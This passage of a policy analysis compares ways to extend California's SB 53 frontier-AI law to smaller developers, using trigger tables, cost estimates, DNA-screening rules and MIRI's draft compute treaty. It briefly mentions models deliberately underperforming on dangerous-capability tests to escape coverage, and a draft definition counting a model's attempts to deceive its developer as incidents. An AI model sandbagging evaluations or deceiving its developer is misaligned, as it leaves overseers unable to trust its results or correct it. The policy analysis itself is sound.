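Lawmakers who want to cover smaller developers later have to decide what will bring a developer under the law and what the developer must then do. They could lower the computing threshold, or they could cover models that come close to the best ones or do well on tests of dangerous abilities. Coverage could also begin on a set date or after a serious incident. The duties could be as light as filling in a form, and some could fall on cloud companies or DNA suppliers instead of the developer.

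A good trigger lets developers know in advance whether the law applies to them and lets outsiders verify that. It should also be hard to evade and should apply before anyone is hurt. California's instructions for the yearly review of SB 53's definitions, as AGORA reproduces them, cover advance knowledge and outside verification but not evasion or timing.

| Trigger | Can a developer know in advance? | Can outsiders verify it? | How could a developer avoid it? | Does it apply before harm? |
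|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date on which a lower computing number takes effect | Yes | Partly, if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training data | Publish before the date, or train just below the number | Yes, if legislators chose the date and number well |
| A computing number that falls as methods improve | Yes, if the number is fixed when training starts | Partly, as above | Train just below the number, or distil a stronger model | Yes, if the number falls fast enough |
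| A fixed distance behind the best model | No, because it depends on rivals | Yes, on public tests | Make the model do badly on the tests | Only if testing comes before release |
| A dangerous-capability result | Only roughly | Yes, if independent testers have full access | Test weakly or not at all | Only if testing comes before release |
| A serious incident | No | Often not | Fail to notice or report it | Not for the first incident |

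### Dates and falling numbers

A date is the simplest trigger. If a statute extends safety duties on January 1, 2028 to models trained with more than 10^24 operations, developers know well in advance which models it will cover. But legislators have to guess what developers will be able to do with 10^24 operations by then. A company with a nearly finished model might also rush to publish it in December 2027.

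Lawmakers can also use a date to force a decision. Congress's hazardous waste deadline came with fallback rules that would have applied if the agency had done nothing. An AI law could set a threshold of 10^24 that applies unless an agency adopts a better one by the deadline.

A falling number is meant to keep up with better training methods. Suppose California's threshold had started at 10^26 in January 2026 and fallen each year by the factor *g* by which methods improve. After *t* years it would be:

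T = 10^26 / g^t

The next table gives the threshold for January 2028 under three of the efficiency estimates discussed earlier. It assumes, as before, that 10^26 operations cost $100 million.

| Yearly improvement | Threshold in January 2028 | Cost of training at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | $2.8 million |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^23 | $390,000 |

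An agency that chose 3 when the true rate was 6 would set the 2028 threshold four times too high. The choice also determines who has to comply. On the 16-fold schedule, the $283,000 paperwork cost calculated earlier would be nearly three-quarters of the cost of training the smallest covered model.

Developers could still plan ahead even as the compute threshold fell, if the law applied the threshold in force when they began training. A harder problem is that the law would keep covering abilities that were at the frontier in early 2026, however well people had learned to defend against them. An agency could stop lowering the threshold once an ability had become harmless, but it would then have to measure danger directly, which legislators use compute thresholds partly to avoid.

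*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested a way to extend coverage without estimating efficiency. Regulation would start with models that "could" have dangerous capabilities, which at first would mean the most advanced ones. Once regulators had identified some dangerous models, they could work out which training runs were likely to produce others, even if those runs no longer advanced the state of the art. For example, if three models trained with about 5 × 10^24 operations all gave expert help with hacking, a regulator could set the compute threshold slightly below that. This would rest on better evidence than a forecast, but the law would never cover the first few dangerous small models in time, because regulators would need evidence from them to set the threshold.

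### Measuring what models can do

A law could cover every model within a set distance of the best one. If legislators measured that distance in computation, for instance by covering any model trained with at least 1% of the computation used for the largest, the threshold would rise as developers trained larger models. Smaller models would then lose coverage each year, so this version would not address the danger in finding (n).

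Measuring how far a model trails the frontier in ability works better. The law might apply to any model that matches the best one of 18 months earlier on a chosen set of tests. It would cover the leading open-weight models, which are about four to seven months behind. But a developer could not know before training whether its model would be covered, and a rival's release could later change that. A model that was a year behind when published would also fall outside the 18-month limit six months later, though it could do as much damage as before. Legislators who worry about absolute danger should compare new models with a fixed reference, such as the first model that gave novices useful help with a biological weapon.

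That comparison is a dangerous-capability test, which comes closer than the other triggers to measuring the danger itself. The main difficulty is deciding who has to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that if a law covers developers only when their models prove dangerous, developers have a reason not to check for danger. A law can avoid this by requiring a test of every model above a low computing threshold and reserving heavier duties for models with worrying results, so that a developer with a harmless model would have few duties beyond the test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a similar use of computing thresholds in treaty proposals, as an "initial filter" for models that may be high-risk.

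Publishing the test's questions would let a developer train its model to answer them badly, but keeping them secret would make it harder for an honest developer to predict the result. The testers would also need permission to retrain the model, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss-120b, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it.

California may soon have auditors who could check such tests. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom signed two bills setting standards for outside auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for auditing whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with rules on their independence. However, developers below SB 53's threshold would have no catastrophic-risk duties for an auditor to check until the Legislature added some.

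### Waiting for an incident

A serious incident would persuade more legislators than any forecast, but only after people had been harmed. It might also be hard to trace to a particular model. Reports of recent AI-assisted attacks on governments did not identify the models involved, so those attacks might not have triggered a law that required an incident "involving a model below the threshold."

Legislators could reduce the delay by counting near misses as safety incidents. Under SB 53 as enacted, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The July 2025 version counted the theft itself, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That version also counted a model's attempts to deceive its developer, even without proof that they increased catastrophic risk. Broader definitions like these would give more warning,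 but only if smaller developers had to report incidents, which they don't have to do now.

An incident is probably more useful for speeding up a decision than for determining coverage. For example, a statute could require an agency to propose new rules within 90 days of an incident. This would be more demanding than the duty to report on smaller developers that legislators removed from SB 53, since the agency would have to act even if it did not find a risk.

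### Acting before the weights are public

A developer cannot recall published weights, so most safety duties are useful for an open-weight model only if they apply before publication. Triggers based on dates or training compute can apply in time because the developer knows both before training. Triggers based on a model's abilities can do so only if the law requires a test and then a delay before release. An incident involving the model itself comes too late, although an incident involving another developer's model might trigger rules for the next release.

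SB 53 lets a frontier developer publish its transparency report at the same time as it releases the model. That matters little for a closed model, but people may have downloaded thousands of copies of an open one before officials read the report. An extension to open-weight developers would therefore need to require something like 30 days' notice before release, and a developer facing competition would probably object to the wait.

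### What should a small developer owe?

The lightest duty is to register and report incidents. Anderljung and colleagues listed registration as one way for regulators to see what developers were doing, and treated licensing as a stricter option. California could extend the basic report it already requires from smaller frontier developers, but officials could not learn from that report how much computing power the developer used or what the model can do.

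A better form would ask for the training computation, the results of any safety tests, whether the developer had distilled another model, and whether it planned to publish the weights. Completing it would cost about $4,000 if it took 40 hours at the wage used earlier. Registration would help legislators judge whether finding (n) was coming true, but it would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. Incident reports would add less information about open-weight models, because their developers often can't see what users do.

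A capability test before publication would provide much more information. Running one can be cheap. A full attempt at AISI's simulated network with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so ten attempts would cost about $460. Building the network and paying experts to interpret the results cost far more, but a government institute could do that once for all developers. Biological tests are harder to share because officials may not want to give dozens of startups details of dangerous procedures, but government staff could run those tests themselves.

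Legislators would also have to decide what happens after a bad result. Anderljung and colleagues recommended standard rules that link a model's assessed risk to how its developer may release it. A safe model could be released without restrictions, a very dangerous one might stay private, and a model in between would get extra safeguards. Those safeguards are weak for open-weight models because users can train many of them away, so legislators would often have to choose between allowing and forbidding publication. SB 53 contains no direct ban on release, but it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

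A full framework suits a company that trains one powerful model after another. The framework SB 53 requires covers ten subjects, and large developers must review it every year. A startup with a single model would spend much of the $283,000 describing procedures for a very small staff. Lawmakers would do better to require a shorter plan, and only from a developer whose model had produced worrying test results.

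### Cloud companies, model hosts and DNA suppliers

Legislators could also regulate the companies that small developers depend on instead of the developers themselves. For large training runs, the most obvious candidates are cloud companies. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI. At that speed, a run of 5 × 10^24 operations would take ten years on 16 chips or about two months on 1,000. Most startups would have to rent 1,000 chips, and the cloud company would know who had rented them and for how long.

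A law could make cloud companies report large chip rentals, which would cost small developers almost nothing and help regulators find developers who don't register. But a customer could split its work between providers or rent chips abroad, and the rental records wouldn't show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Most retraining of published models would also go unnoticed, because it needs too few chips to stand out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reviews stronger measures designed to stop training runs, including licences for large data centres and hardware that allows only authorised training above a limit.

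Model hosts could have duties at a later stage. A website that distributes weights could check that the developer had filed its test results before listing the model. A company that runs open-weight models for customers could also refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious ones. These duties would affect people who use the main American services, probably including most ordinary users, but a determined attacker could download the model elsewhere and run it privately.

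DNA suppliers already have more detailed rules than either. NTI explains that under the White House policy of November 2026, a benchtop machine that makes DNA may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, apart from some limited offline use. The operators of that software must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

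These penalties work only on people who want federal money. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that would cover every supplier, with binding rules within a year and a review every two years. One of the bills would create a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review. Hopkins thinks a national law could also lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep their access to American customers.

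Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the problem with voluntary checks from a supplier's point of view. Screening delays some orders and loses others, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. One careless supplier can also undermine the screening that all the others do. The same is probably true of model hosts, which is a good reason for a state to regulate all of them if it regulates any.

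Gammack also warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it still works but no longer resembles anything in the screening databases. Suppliers' checks will therefore become less reliable as models improve, unless screening improves too. NTI's proposed law would have the government test screening software against sequences designed by AI. Even effective screening would not address cyberattacks, so duties on suppliers can replace only some of the duties a legislature might place on developers.

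### Proposals to stop development

Some people want thresholds far below those in any current law, to prevent dangerous models from being built at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made this case in TIME in March 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought was much too short. The forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces large parts of his article.

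Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would "move it downward over the coming years to compensate for more efficient training algorithms", though he didn't give a number or a schedule. This is the falling threshold described above, except that it would ban training runs above the threshold instead of requiring disclosure. He also wanted governments to shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

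Yudkowsky argued that people normally learn from their mistakes, but that a mistake with superhuman AI would kill everyone. He estimated that making such AI safe could take 30 years or more. The one exception he considered was for systems trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet. Someone worried about engineered pathogens would be unlikely to exempt those systems first, but Yudkowsky was mainly worried about an AI that could plan and act against people, which a narrow biological model is less likely to do.

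One commenter on the forum post said the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of disaster above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%, since bombing data centres could start a nuclear war. Another expected diplomacy and sanctions to come before any use of force, and thought smaller countries might simply comply.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 turns the idea of a ceiling into detailed rules. The United States and China would lead a coalition that applied these limits:

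| Training computation | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using approved methods |
| Over 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Over 10^23 spent on further training of an existing model | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |

The prohibition starts at a hundredth of California's threshold. Scher and colleagues would rather have set limits by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They therefore chose a level at which they did not expect models trained with current methods to be dangerous, leaving some margin for those methods to improve. The prohibition would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that treaty proposals generally use lower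 thresholds than existing laws do.

Under the treaty, a technical body can also revise the numbers, and its head can do so immediately if waiting would create a security risk. An emergency change lasts 30 days and then needs the approval of an executive council. The council at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto the change. This process is much quicker than the EU's procedure for amending its threshold, but it depends on the two rivals continuing to agree.

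Lowering the compute threshold alone would not be enough. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. After four years of improvement at that rate, an ability that had required 10^24 operations would require about 1.2 × 10^22, which the same chips could perform in nine days. Eventually, governments would have to monitor home computers. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step that Scher and colleagues concede is controversial and normally a bad idea.

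These measures would be far too strict for a disclosure law. SB 53 requires companies to explain their precautions as they keep building more powerful models. If it misses a developer, the public loses some information, and legislators can correct the gap later. A treaty meant to prevent superintelligence could fail completely if one project escaped it, so its drafters accept much greater losses to leave a wide margin. They acknowledge that these would include useful AI, America's technological lead and some commercial secrecy.

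People who share MIRI's view of the danger would think that a registration form for startups achieves very little, while those who don't would see no reason to prohibit thousands of harmless experiments. Both groups could still support some of the same early steps, because MIRI proposes introducing its treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and measures to build confidence between countries.

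### One model under each trigger

Suppose a startup called Calder has $20 million in revenue. In January 2028 it begins training a model using 5 × 10^24 operations, about as many as Scher and colleagues estimate were used to train gpt-oss-120b. It plans to publish the weights in July 2028. On tests of its ability to hack and to help with biological weapons, the finished model matches a frontier model released in July 2027.

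The current SB 53 would not apply to Calder because Calder used only 5% of the computation required for coverage. The next table is based on a hypothetical extended law under which any developer that used more than a set amount of computation would have to register and complete a test. If its model matched a dangerous one, the developer would also have to publish a short safety plan and give 30 days' notice before release.

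| Trigger | Does it apply to Calder? | When would Calder know? | What would Calder owe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold drops to 10^25 on January 1, 2028 | No | Before training | Nothing |
| Threshold drops to 10^24 on January 1, 2028 | Yes | Before training | Registration and a test, then a plan and notice |
| Threshold falls threefold a year from 2026 | No | Before training | Nothing |
| Threshold falls sixfold a year from 2026 | Yes | Before training | Registration and a test, then a plan and notice |
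| At least 1% of the largest run's computation | No | Before training, if the largest run is public | Nothing |
| As able as the best model of 6 months earlier | No | After testing | Nothing |
| As able as the best model of 18 months earlier | Yes | After testing | A plan and notice |
| Dangerous-capability result | Yes, if someone tests the model | After testing | A plan and notice |
| Serious incident | Only after harm, unless another model caused an earlier incident | After the incident | An incident report, and a plan for its next model |
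| MIRI's draft treaty | Yes | Before training | It could not train the model without a special exemption |

Calder would fall far short of the 1% test. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in July 2025, the largest in January 2028 will use about 2.8 × 10^28, and Calder's run will use about 0.02% of that. The European Commission could designate Calder's model despite its size, but someone would first have to bring it to the Commission's attention.

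On the sixfold schedule, Calder could try to stay just below 2.8 × 10^24 operations by relying more on distillation. A clause like the one New York repealed might have covered the resulting model, but only if the teacher was a frontier model. If Calder kept to its original plan, it would register in January for about $4,000 and send the model for testing in May.

Given these results, Calder could sell access to the model instead of publishing the weights, which would let it watch for misuse but disappoint customers who wanted to run the model themselves. It could also remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model again, though OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss-120b suggests that this might not remove the ability. If the law required only disclosure, Calder could file its plan in June, wait 30 days and publish the weights, giving officials a month to warn hospitals and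 software companies before anyone could download the model.
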